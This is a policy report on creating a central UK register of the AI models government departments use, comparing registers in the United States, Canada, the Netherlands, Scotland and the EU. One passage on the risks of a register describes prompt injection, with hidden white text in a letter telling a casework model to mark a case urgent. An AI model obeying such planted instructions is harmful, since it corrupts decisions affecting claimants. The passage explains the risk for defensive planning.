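A register would save the most time in the first step. DWP and the Foreign Office each took six working days to answer Spencer's question about Chinese models. They would move faster in an emergency, but a department that did not know which model its casework system used would still have to wait for the supplier to tell it. A register would help with that system only if the department had already asked the supplier and recorded the answer.

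Without a central record, officials could try searching their networks for AI models. Six US federal agencies have done similar searches for hardware. In a report on Chinese cyber threats, the GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed how they had looked for "covered equipment", using evidence such as screenshots of network scans or inventory searches. A scan can find a camera plugged into an office network, but it cannot show which model a supplier's system relies on. Even when a department's own software calls a model directly, encrypted traffic may show only that the software contacted a cloud company's AI service, not which model it used.

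The backup is the hardest part of the entry to get right. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told the House committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in one of its larger systems could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. If government tools vary as much, officials with a register that gave only model names could count the affected services but not identify which would take months to fix.

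For some services, staff are the best backup. While Universal Credit was offline, self-employed claimants could not submit the monthly earnings reports that determine their payments. In its reply to Davies, DWP said it asked them to report at a jobcentre or had a case manager call them, and described taking the services offline as part of "well-rehearsed plans". This shows the value of preparing each service for failure, which no central list can replace. Such backup can also take many staff. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that the department moved 1,400 staff to answering phones.

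A central list shows when several services need the same backup, which even very good departmental plans can miss. If 40 teams in a department all switch to Gemini, they may exceed the number of requests the department's account can send. The centre could also negotiate with the developer on behalf of every affected department, instead of leaving each to do so alone.

### What the guidance asks for

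The Government Cyber Security Policy Handbook already expects departments to have communication plans for notifying the relevant bodies of an attack, according to a reply by Ian Murray in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025). These plans help the centre learn that a department has a problem, but they do not help it identify which other departments might have the same one.

The government also has a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. In a parliamentary debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Jaguar Land Rover Cyber-attack*, the government said the code sets out how AI developers should design and operate systems securely. The code also covers organisations that run AI systems, which should keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them.

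A department that followed the code would have most of the information it needed to answer the centre's call at noon. The code applies to each organisation separately, so it does not call for combining the inventories. The government therefore does not contradict itself by recommending inventories to everyone else while keeping no central list of models, but it would struggle to argue that such lists are impractical.

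In May 2026 the American cyber security agency CISA and its G7 partners, including the UK, published more detailed guidance on the contents of AI products. It sets out minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", which is a supplier's list of what its product contains. CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that the list should cover models, datasets, software components, providers and licences. The elements are not mandatory.

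Such a document would solve much of the problem with the casework system, because the department would receive the model's name with the product. The department would have to add which services depended on the product and what harm a failure would do, since the supplier may not know. It would also need a new version whenever the supplier changed the model, because a document supplied only with the original contract might be out of date within months.

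The House report of 20 November groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Enforcing those bans would require records of which models were in use.

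Such records have to cover more than purchases, as the companies that the committees investigated show. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States. One helps run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Yet neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny.

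DoorDash was still able to tell the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those whose computing and running costs came to $5,000 or more. Such a threshold makes a list much easier to compile, and could work for a government that wants to know where it spends most on AI. It would be a poor rule for emergencies, because a scanner that flags a few hundred urgent letters might cost less than $5,000 to run and so be left off the list.

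The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one before it goes into other products. That is a good argument for recording a model's origins early. But the comparison probably exaggerates the cost of removal, because replacing a language model doesn't involve taking equipment off masts, and DoorDash says it could switch models almost at once for most of its uses.

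### The risks of keeping a list

A detailed list would also help attackers. Many AI tools read documents from strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document for the model to follow. A letter to DWP might include a line in tiny white type telling the model to mark the sender's case as urgent. Some models resist such tricks better than others, so an attacker who knew which version the department used could test tricks on the same version until one worked. If the model was open-weight, they could do this on their own computer without anyone noticing.

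A central list would also put in one place information that an attacker would otherwise have to collect from dozens of departments. This is a serious argument against publishing every model's version together with each tool's permissions, but a much weaker one against an internal register that only a few officials can open. The government has already accepted a similar risk with its confidential list of old IT systems, which would probably be more valuable to an attacker because it shows which systems are most likely to fail.

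Keeping the models secret offers limited protection. If the National Cyber Security Centre is right that AI-assisted attackers mostly rely on familiar weaknesses, they can do a lot of damage without knowing which model a department has chosen. The government could reduce the remaining risk by storing the models' permissions separately from their names. It would also need a copy of the record on a system that would stay online if the main network were attacked, or officials might lose access to it when they needed it.

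False assurance is a harder problem. In the noon example, an official might search the register, find the chatbot, the scanner and the consultation tool, and tell the minister that three services are affected. If nobody had recorded the model inside the casework system, the minister would not know that a fourth was affected too. Officials might also stop looking, whereas without a register they would at least know that they had to ask everyone.

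This is a realistic worry, because DSIT admitted that its data on the government's old IT systems was too incomplete to rank them. But an incomplete list doesn't have to mislead if it marks what is unknown. If the entry for the casework system read "model unknown, supplier asked on 3 November", officials would know to make that supplier one of their first calls at noon. If the entry were blank or missing, they would assume that the system contained no AI.

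Even if every entry is honest, a register may be incomplete, so it is better evidence that a service uses a model than that no service does. An official could safely start calling the teams it listed, but would need other evidence before telling Parliament that the government used no models from a particular company. To test how complete the register was, the centre could pick a model twice a year, ask departments and their main suppliers to find every use of it, and compare the results with the register. If the register listed seven of the ten uses they found, it would still be a good starting point in an emergency, as long as officials didn't present it to ministers as complete.

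## How registers in other countries have worked

Several governments already keep central registers of AI, and outsiders have had time to test some of them. The United States register is the oldest and largest of the four in the table, and Scotland's is the closest comparison within the United Kingdom.

| Register | What the duty rests on | What an entry describes | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
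| United States | An Act of Congress, with instructions from the White House budget office | One use of AI, whether planned, current or recently ended | 3,611 in the 2025 edition, published in April 2026 |
| Canada | A government strategy | One AI system, including early research projects | More than 400 at launch in November 2025 |
| Netherlands | Government policy and ministries' promises to parliament | One algorithm, including simple sets of rules | 1,421 in April 2026 |
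| Scotland | A ministerial mandate, introduced in phases | One AI system or project, in use or in development | No current count found |

The counts are not a ranking, because a Dutch decision tree and an American plan to buy a chatbot each count as one entry.

### What American agencies must report

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and Congress made this a legal duty two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act also requires agencies to share their inventories with each other and with the public, according to GAO. The inventory requirement has survived two changes of president. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025 but kept the inventories. In the UK, by contrast, ministers could drop the ATRS without asking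 Parliament.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the rules for the latest edition in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Each entry covers one "use case", which is close to a deployment. Agencies must list uses that they are developing, buying, piloting or running, as well as those they have ended since the previous edition. They must include AI embedded in other software and AI that an outside company developed for them. If they are unsure about a use, they should list it.

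Agencies file only a short return for common office tools. OMB lists 20 everyday purposes, such as summarising meetings, drafting documents and writing code, and each agency certifies which of them it uses AI for. For example, OSHRC (2025), a small agency that settles workplace safety disputes, entered "Microsoft 365 apps" for editing images and video, with between 1 and 100 users. The form has columns for the product and the number of users, but none for the model. But it collects information about general assistants that the ATRS usually does not. In April 2026, an OMB official could say that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

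The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic research. They can also withhold entries from the public version on grounds such as freedom of information exemptions. OMB tells them to remove only the sensitive details where possible, and does not let them withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

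These exclusions can make the public list much shorter than the internal one. GAO found in an audit that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, which left 61 for the public list.

US federal agencies report once a year. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the 2025 edition, and agencies had until 22 December to send their entries to OMB and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) describes the combined list, which covers 56 agencies and was last updated by OMB on 14 April. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). OMB encourages agencies to update their public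 lists during the year, but an official using the combined list in December 2026 would be relying on information that was mostly about a year old.

### Whether an American entry identifies the model

OMB's form has a field for the vendor's name, "if applicable", but none for the name or version of a model. The previous form included contract identifiers, which a researcher could have used to find the contract, but FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* reports that the 2025 form replaced them with the question about vendors.

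Many agencies leave that question blank. In the 2025 inventory they labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI is the principal basis for decisions with serious effects, such as whether someone can get benefits. They filled in the vendor field for only 115 of these, or 26 per cent. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent copy of those 115 entries, shows how much the answers vary. The table gives seven of these answers.

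| Use and agency | What the agency entered as the vendor | What this reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational Assessment Assistant Tool, Social Security Administration | "Microsoft / OpenAI" | Probably its developer, but not which model |
| Chatbot for staff questions about policy, Drug Enforcement Administration | "OpenAI" | Its developer, but not which model |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | "Microsoft" | The seller of the product, who may not have developed the model |
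| Mobile Fortify, Immigration and Customs Enforcement | A note that NEC supplies the border agency, through which immigration officers get access | The supplier and the agency in between, but no version |
| License Plate Reader 1, FBI | "AI Service Provider" | Nothing |
| Facial recognition for locating vulnerable people, Immigration and Customs Enforcement | "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)" | Nothing, because the agency withheld the name |
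| Environmental monitoring system, Savannah River National Laboratory | "Python" | Nothing; Python is a programming language |

None of the seven entries gives a version, but the Mobile Fortify entry shows that an agency can describe a chain of suppliers in a sentence if it knows who they are.

The inventory can still be useful when the government needs to find a developer's products quickly. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. OMB could have found the affected teams by searching the inventory's text for Anthropic's Claude. GovExec counted 25 mentions of the model, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

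The figure of 25 is best read as a minimum, because the search would have missed other uses. The Pentagon, where the dispute began, does not report to the inventory. The search would also not have found uses where an agency left the vendor blank, or bought a product built on Claude and entered only the seller's name. GovExec also counted 102 uses of a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and OMB could not tell from the product's name which models those uses relied on.

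### Errors and omissions in the American inventory

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies in 2023. Three had reported no uses of AI, and the other 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given full information for every use. The other 15 had left out required details or made mistakes, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories. All of these recommendations were still open in GAO's published updates, most of which date from spring and summer 2024. The departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had each sent GAO a newer inventory, but GAO found gaps in both.

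The later IRS audit shows how uses go missing inside a single agency. When the IRS first published a list in August 2022, it reported only 10 uses. It had already begun another 43, but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a tool to spot staff who might misuse its systems, but did not list the tool until June 2025. GAO also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases, and that more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency. IRS officials said that the definition of AI had changed over time and that it took a while to tell every unit about the rules. The agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included better quality checks.

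The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had a legal duty to report its uses of AI but published no inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. GAO criticised this record in May. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the agency's inspector general had since found a pilot missing from the list, in which a model looked for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered this a high-impact use. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted six recommendations, including one to create a process for collecting every use of AI, but the inspector general will close them only when the agency provides evidence that it has acted.

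Public entries can also disappear without explanation. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the 2024 one. Yet the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page describes the 2024 list as a significant expansion with "more information about more use cases". A reader comparing the two lists cannot tell whether the FBI stopped using Rekognition or decided to withhold the entry.

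Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and interviewed current and former federal technologists. More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. Some offices listed statistical programming languages as uses of AI while others did not, and different offices gave the same tool different risk ratings. Some agencies also failed to give each use a permanent identification number, so researchers had to match uses by name to follow them from one year to the next.

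Some of the disagreement about risk comes from the definition. In 2024 an agency had to apply extra safeguards if AI "significantly" influenced an outcome that affected people's rights or safety. The 2025 test was whether AI was the "principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses up to minimum safety practices or stop them, and some removed the label around that time. They may have had good reasons, but officials have an incentive to decide that a label does not apply when it would bring them extra work.

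Even the growth of the inventory is hard to interpret. GovExec and Global Government Forum reported that the number of uses had risen by 105 per cent in a year, because they compared the 2025 total with an early count of 1,757 for 2024. Late entries later raised the 2024 total to 2,133, which makes the increase 69 per cent. NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425, accounts for more than a quarter of that increase. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had mainly changed what it reported, not how much AI it used. Sources also differ on the number of agencies. OMB gives 56, while Brookings counted 41 that had documented individual uses.

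More agencies contribute now than in 2023, when Brookings counted only 21, none of them small. OMB has also put the combined data for the last two editions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so researchers no longer have to collect dozens of separate files. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that some agencies had published less detail in 2025 than the year before. She gave the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had previously explained how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses.

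### Canada's register from existing documents

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents it as part of the government's AI strategy for the public service. The strategy is a policy rather than a law, so the register lacks the legal backing of the American inventory.

Canadian officials assembled the register from documents the government already had, rather than starting by asking every department to fill in a new form. These documents included assessments of automated decisions, replies to access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and descriptions of the personal data that departments hold. The Government of Canada calls the result a "minimum viable product", an early version with basic features that it can improve after hearing from users.

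Building a register from existing disclosures is quick and produces one searchable list, but it misses any tool that nobody had asked about and that no rule had required officials to document. An old parliamentary answer might also describe a tool that the department has since changed. Global News reported that Joanna Redden, an academic at Western University in Ontario, had already compiled a database of hundreds of federal uses of AI, so the government was partly catching up with an outsider.

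The register's first version covers more than 400 systems or projects at every stage from early research to daily use. It includes each system's purpose, its current or intended use and whether the government built it in-house, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. These details would help a department find another team working on the same problem, which is one of the register's stated aims, but they would not be enough to find every system that relied on a particular version of GPT.

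### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch Algorithm Register covers algorithms in general, not only AI. One entry describes how the healthcare inspectorate decides which new care providers to look at first. Providers fill in a form, which goes into a system called NiZo, and a decision tree then ranks them. The entry lists the algorithm as "impactful" and in use, with a completed data protection assessment, and was last changed on 16 April 2026. The description identifies the system and the method but no language model, because the tree follows rules that people wrote.

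The Dutch register shows each algorithm's category, any impact assessments and whether it is in use. These details suit the register's main purpose, which is to let people see how the government makes decisions about them. This is a sensitive subject in the Netherlands after several scandals over discriminatory systems. Brookings notes that one of the scandals helped to bring down a government.

Ministries and local authorities both publish in the Algorithm Register. Its *Dashboard* (2026) shows 513 affiliated organisations in June 2026. The register held 1,421 descriptions in April, fewer than three for each of those organisations on average.

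For its first two years the register was very incomplete. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, calculated in December 2024 that public bodies had published about 2 per cent of their impactful algorithms. Ministries had supplied 4 per cent of the entries. The 2 per cent figure depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist, which nobody knows exactly, and Open State was arguing for faster publication. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the register to have been close to complete.

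The Dutch parliament passed several motions about the slow progress. In response, ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, the government told parliament. Some also set dates for the larger group of impactful algorithms. The infrastructure ministry told each of its organisations to publish at least one of these in 2025 and planned to publish the rest by 2026, according to a government letter. An organisation could easily meet the 2025 target by publishing only the algorithm that was simplest to describe.

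In another Dutch government letter, from 2025, the finance ministry reported that the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms. The authority had dealt with 39 of them, combining some that belonged together, which produced 35 published entries. The letter also shows how many are left, which the register alone does not. The ministry warned that the final total could change.

In a Dutch government letter, the social affairs ministry attributed delays to a shortage of people with the right skills. It said the staff who could describe an algorithm were also needed to modernise old computer systems. British departments would probably face the same conflict, because they still have many old systems to replace.

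### Scotland's disputed mandate

Scotland launched a voluntary AI register in March 2023. The Scottish Government later announced in *Increasing AI transparency* that Scotland would be the first part of the UK to make registration compulsory across the public sector, starting with the government's own departments. The register covers systems in development as well as those in use, according to its official description, *Scottish AI Register*.

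Sources disagree on whether Scottish public bodies must use the register. In a 2026 reply to a parliamentary committee, the Scottish Government said that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector". GovInsider's *Governing AI in the legislative gap*, an article about Scotland's new AI strategy, describes the register as "currently voluntary" and says it gives little idea of how much AI the public sector uses. Both could be partly right if ministers have told every public body to register but have begun applying the rule only to government departments.

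The register's scope is also unclear. The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, a reply to an FOI request, says that public bodies must record all AI use "which is not being centrally delivered", along with AI still in development. This seems to leave out tools supplied centrally to everyone, which may be the ones most staff use. Scotland has no other central register of AI, according to the reply. If the register had been complete and up to date, the Scottish Government could have answered the FOI request for a list of its AI systems with a link, instead of refusing it on cost.

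### The European Union's database

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for an EU-wide database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whether someone qualifies for public benefits. Developers must register these systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register that they are using them. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

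The Act requires a developer to give its own name and the system's trade name, but the list of required details has no separate item for another company's model used inside the system. A benefits agency could therefore register a product correctly without anyone recording that it runs on GPT.

Under the original Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Even on the original timetable, the database would have had only four months of registrations by December 2026, too few to judge how complete it will be. The Act does not bind British departments, but a British supplier that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to register it there.

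### What goes with fuller reporting

Firm deadlines seem to help fill registers. Dutch ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. According to the Dutch dashboard, the register grew by 21 descriptions between July and August that year, 62 between October and November, and 81 between November and December. From January to April 2026 it grew by 24 to 34 a month. Local authorities also add entries, and the ministries' promise covered only some algorithms, so the deadline may not explain the whole rise. But the timing fits, and British departments also published the ATRS records they had promised by the end of 2025.

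Legislation appears to do more to keep a register going than to make it complete. The American inventory, which is required by law, continued under presidents with very different views on AI, but the Small Business Administration ignored the law for years. An auditor with access to internal documents and staff exposed that failure and the tools missing from the IRS's inventory.

The scope of the form matters as much as its legal status. American agencies have to report Copilot because OMB gave them a short return for common office tools, which takes little effort to complete. OMB never asked for model versions, so agencies do not have to report them. There is no sign that agencies would refuse to give a version if the form had a field for it, but judging by their record with the vendor field, many would leave it blank unless somebody checked.

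There are only four registers to compare, and they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. The American federal government employs about two million civilians, roughly four times as many as the British civil service, and its agencies range from huge departments to commissions with a few dozen staff. Congress can require all of them to report by statute and attach conditions to their budgets. British ministers could require departments to report without legislation, but would need other means to reach councils and police forces, which the Dutch register covers as well as ministries. Britain's smaller government should make a central list easier to compile, but it would not make embedded models easier to find.

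## Proposals for a central register and the objections to them

The government has begun planning a central repository that would give the Cabinet Office's Future Civil Service team the centralised view it wants of AI deployment across departments. No completion date appears to be public.

In February, Ian Murray replied for the government to a question about a register by pointing to the ATRS. His reply, on Parallel Parliament, mentioned no such plan.

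### The teams behind the repository

Future Civil Service is a reform programme led by the Cabinet Secretary, Dame Antonia Romeo. In June, Markson (2026) reported in *‘Make it happen, make it better, make it count’* that the Cabinet Office had recently appointed a director general for the programme and that every department was preparing a plan to adopt more technology and AI. The team could use those plans as a first draft of its repository, although they may leave out tools that departments have used for years.

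An advert for the programme's AI and innovation director, reposted by the jobs site TechSpark, gives a better idea of what the team wants to know. The director would inherit a small team and "track progress of departmental AI initiatives" through agreed approval and reporting mechanisms. This tracking would help officials decide which initiatives to stop and which to expand. They need each project's cost and results to decide that, but usually not the version of the model it uses. The advert does not mention recording models, and "AI deployment" need not include them either. The repository could therefore be a good list of projects and still leave Spencer's question unanswered.

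The AI Taskforce, which also promotes AI in public services, reports to Romeo and Kanishka Narayan, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. A unit called GovAI is reportedly part of that office too, but the announcement of the taskforce does not mention it, and GovAI's role in the repository is unclear. Unless these teams agree on a single form, departments may have to describe the same tools several times.

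### A model registry in official guidance

Government guidance already provides for a list of models. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale*, from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), appeared on a CDDO website in May 2026. The CDDO had become part of the Government Digital Service the year before. The document is a "reference operating model", a template for how public bodies should run AI services. It is labelled "Version 1.0", so it is more than a draft, but it does not show that any department works this way.

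The template includes a "Model Registry" that lists each model's version, origins, owner and risk tier, with a link to its ATRS record and a plan for retiring it. Under the template, this registry should exist "at department or cross-government level". Separate registries in every department would satisfy that wording, but the centre would still have to ask each department which models it had recorded. The template's table of who is accountable for each task, from security testing to the decision to go live, has no row for the registry.

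The guidance is more precise about updates. It covers five kinds, including a new prompt, retraining and a model change by the supplier. The response to each depends on the service's risk tier, and the table shows the responses to a supplier's change.

| Risk tier | Examples | What the team does when the supplier changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Internal searches, low-stakes summaries | Notifies the service's owner |
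| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Repeats its tests and checks for new bias |
| R3, high | Sorting benefit cases, advice with real consequences for the public | Pauses the process, validates the model again and updates the ATRS record |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences | Halts the service until the senior owner approves the revalidated model |

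The rule of "no silent updates" applies to every tier. Each change must be recorded in the registry and the service's decision log, and from tier R2 upwards in its ATRS record too. If the supplier made the change, the service should normally pause until the team has finished testing.

CDDO is inconsistent about which services need an ATRS record. In one passage it expects every AI service to have one, in another it expects them starting at R2, and in a third starting at R3. R2 includes drafting assistants, which the ATRS scope policy mostly exempts, so a rule starting at R2 could fill the largest gap in the standard. But that rule requires a record only "before public exposure", and a department could argue that an assistant for its own staff is never exposed to the public.

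Six months after the guidance appeared, Stephanie Peacock told Parliament that the government did not track AI models centrally. Nobody had combined any registries that departments had set up by then.

### What Spencer, The Citizens and the government want

Ben Spencer has exposed the lack of a central record but has not made a register the main remedy. He argues that government needs robust procurement and security checks, and that it should regulate the harms AI causes rather than the technology itself. A register is compatible with this, since recording a model's name does not restrict its use. But departments could carry out Spencer's checks on each contract without reporting the results centrally.

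The Citizens wants a fuller record and clearer information for the public. The planned repository might provide a fuller record without making information clearer for the public, because benefit claimants would learn nothing from a list that only officials can open.

The government relies on its existing standards and the new repository. In a written answer to Parliament in February, Baroness Lloyd of Effra called the ATRS the "primary mechanism" for informing the public about the data used in AI systems. The government's position on regulation is close to Spencer's. In a June 2025 debate on Westminster Brief, the government's speaker said that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with help from an assurance industry that checks whether AI performs as people expect.

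Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, said in January 2025 that some departments could and should adopt AI faster than others. She wanted consistent governance but not "a completely symmetrical and consistent approach", according to Civil Service World's *Departments 'can go at own pace' with AI adoption, perm sec says*. A register fits this position well because each department can choose its own models and still report them on the same form.

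### Attempts to create a legal duty

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill in September 2024. It would have required public authorities to assess the impact of such systems and publish transparency records about them. The government did not support the bill, arguing that departments already had to follow the ATRS, and the bill did not become law.

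Peers raised the issue again during debates on what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which created the new rights over automated decisions in Article 22C. Some wanted the Act to give the ATRS a statutory basis. Ministers again preferred the existing mandate, and the standard remained a matter of policy.

Their argument had some force, because a policy is easier to revise than a statute and the template for ATRS records has already reached its fourth version. It is weaker when a department publishes late or not at all, because nobody outside government can enforce the policy. Legislation would not have solved Spencer's problem either. The bill covered systems that make or support decisions, so a department could have complied fully and still had no list of the models behind its office assistants.

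Britain is unlikely to pass a dedicated AI law soon. It will first seek international agreement on safeguards, using its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But ministers don't need a law to start a register for their own departments. They made the ATRS mandatory by announcing it, and could do the same with a form for recording AI models.

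### A sample entry

Suppose DWP has launched a chatbot called Benefit Finder, which suggests benefits people might claim. A company called Oxbarrow Digital built it on Quillmere 4.1, a language model from an American developer. The chatbot, company and model are all invented. The table gives a complete register entry for the chatbot and compares it with what a well-written ATRS record would contain.

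| Field | Entry | Already in an ATRS record? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | DWP-0147 | No |
| Tool and purpose | Benefit Finder, a public chatbot that suggests benefits to claim | Yes |
| Organisation | Department for Work and Pensions | Yes |
| Phase | Live | Yes |
| Responsible owner | Head of online guidance | Yes |
| Emergency contacts | Duty phone numbers at DWP and Oxbarrow | No |
| Supplier | Oxbarrow Digital, which built and maintains the chatbot | Yes |
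| Model and version | Quillmere 4.1 | Yes |
| Model's developer | Quillmere, United States | Not reliably |
| Model it was built from | None; Oxbarrow confirmed this in writing | No |
| Host | A cloud company's data centre in London | Sometimes |
| Data | What people type about their circumstances, kept for 30 days | Yes |
| Permissions | Can read published guidance; cannot see or change a claim | Partly |
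| Main risk | A wrong answer leads someone to miss a benefit | Yes |
| Risk tier | R3 | No |
| Backup | Ordinary web pages and a phone line; a test on 12 October 2026 took ten minutes | No |
| Earlier models | Quillmere 3.8, from 13 April to 20 September 2026 | No |
| Last check | 2 November 2026, using Oxbarrow's written reply and the chatbot's logs | No |
| Publication | Public except for contacts, host, permissions and backup | No |

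The ATRS record would fully supply eight of the 19 fields and might partly supply three more. Those eight include the model's name and version, so for a tool like this one the centre could start by copying what DWP had already published. The missing fields are mostly ones that officials would need in an emergency or to judge whether they can trust the entry.

The choice of risk tier could cause disagreement. Benefit Finder gives non-binding guidance, which is one of the examples for R2. But someone who follows its advice may fail to claim money they are entitled to, which makes R3 the better choice. The team would have an incentive to choose R2, because R3 would require it to pause and revalidate the chatbot each time Quillmere released a new version.

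### Decisions for whoever designs the register

A single row for each tool would be the simplest arrangement, but it would combine uses with very different consequences. One team might use a general assistant to write minutes while another uses it to summarise complaints. A row for each deployment would separate these uses but repeat the same facts about the model. The register could avoid the repetition by keeping two linked lists, one of deployments and one of models. If researchers found a fault in Quillmere 4.1, an official would record it once, in the list of models, and could then see every deployment that uses the model. For routine office work, departments could file a short return like the one American agencies use, with the product and model added.

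Departments would also have to find the tools. Funding requests and cloud bills would reveal many of them, but not models embedded in other software, so departments would need to ask their existing suppliers about those. They could start with systems that handle personal data or affect payments, where a missing entry would matter most.

Suppliers would need to disclose each model's name, version and developer, any model it was built from, and the company that runs it, and promise to give notice before a change. The existing requirement to provide "sufficient information" for ATRS records is vague enough for a supplier to withhold a version number. A standard contract clause listing these items would leave less room for that. The Government Digital Service planned to revise the "Buying AI" section of the AI Playbook, the government's handbook for officials, in April 2026. Such guidance can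 recommend the clause for new contracts, but departments would have to negotiate changes to existing ones.

The sample entry shows how an update might work. Quillmere replaces version 3.8 with 4.1 on Monday 21 September. Oxbarrow has warned DWP, which takes the chatbot offline and directs visitors to the ordinary web pages. The team repeats its tests during the week, reopens the chatbot on Friday, and adds the old version and its dates to the entry. Without the warning, DWP might have run an untested model for weeks while its entry still listed the old version.

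Pausing the chatbot for a week at every update could be worse for claimants than a small change in its answers. DWP could reduce the disruption by requiring Oxbarrow to keep version 3.8 running while the team tested 4.1 in private, but this would work only until the developer withdrew the old version. CDDO's presumption in favour of a pause makes sense for a change made without notice, but it does not justify skipping tests beforehand.

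Deciding what to publish is easier if central government keeps one full record and releases part of it. Most readers could safely see which model answers their questions, while contact numbers and permissions stay internal for security. The public version should mark any withheld field, as the ATRS policy recommends.

Enforcement is harder. In February Murray told Parliament that a team seeking money for a tool within the ATRS's scope "must commit to publishing an ATRS record before receiving funds" (Parallel Parliament). The government's guidance on spend controls is less strict, since refusing to commit does not automatically mean the request is rejected. CDDO offers a stronger sanction, treating a missing or outdated ATRS record at R2 or above as a reason to pause the service. Departments would take this seriously, but pausing a useful chatbot because of late paperwork would harm the people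 who rely on it. A department might also ignore the rule and keep the service running. Publishing a quarterly list of overdue entries, with the responsible official's job title, would be a more credible threat.

### Objections on cost, duplication, secrecy and obsolescence

Writing the entries would probably take a modest amount of work. Nobody knows how many AI deployments the British government has, but suppose it had 3,611, the number in the latest American inventory. At five hours each, the upper official estimate for an ATRS record, the entries would take about 18,000 hours, roughly the work of eleven people for a year. Finding the tools and questioning suppliers could easily take longer than writing the entries, and officials would have to keep the entries up to date.

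For comparison, Civil Service World reported that one AI transcription tool summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, saving an estimated total of over 25,000 hours of staff time. These savings would not directly fund a register, but they suggest that 18,000 hours is small next to the amount of work the government expects AI to do. Somebody already counts how often the tool is used, so recording its model as well should take little extra effort.

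Not having a list also costs money. At a UK Parliament hearing on old IT systems, a committee chair asked how officials could identify the funding to fix these systems without a full record of them. Available estimates of the share of systems that are old range from 10 to 60 per cent. Officials who know as little about which AI models they use would have similar trouble budgeting for the withdrawal of a widely used one.

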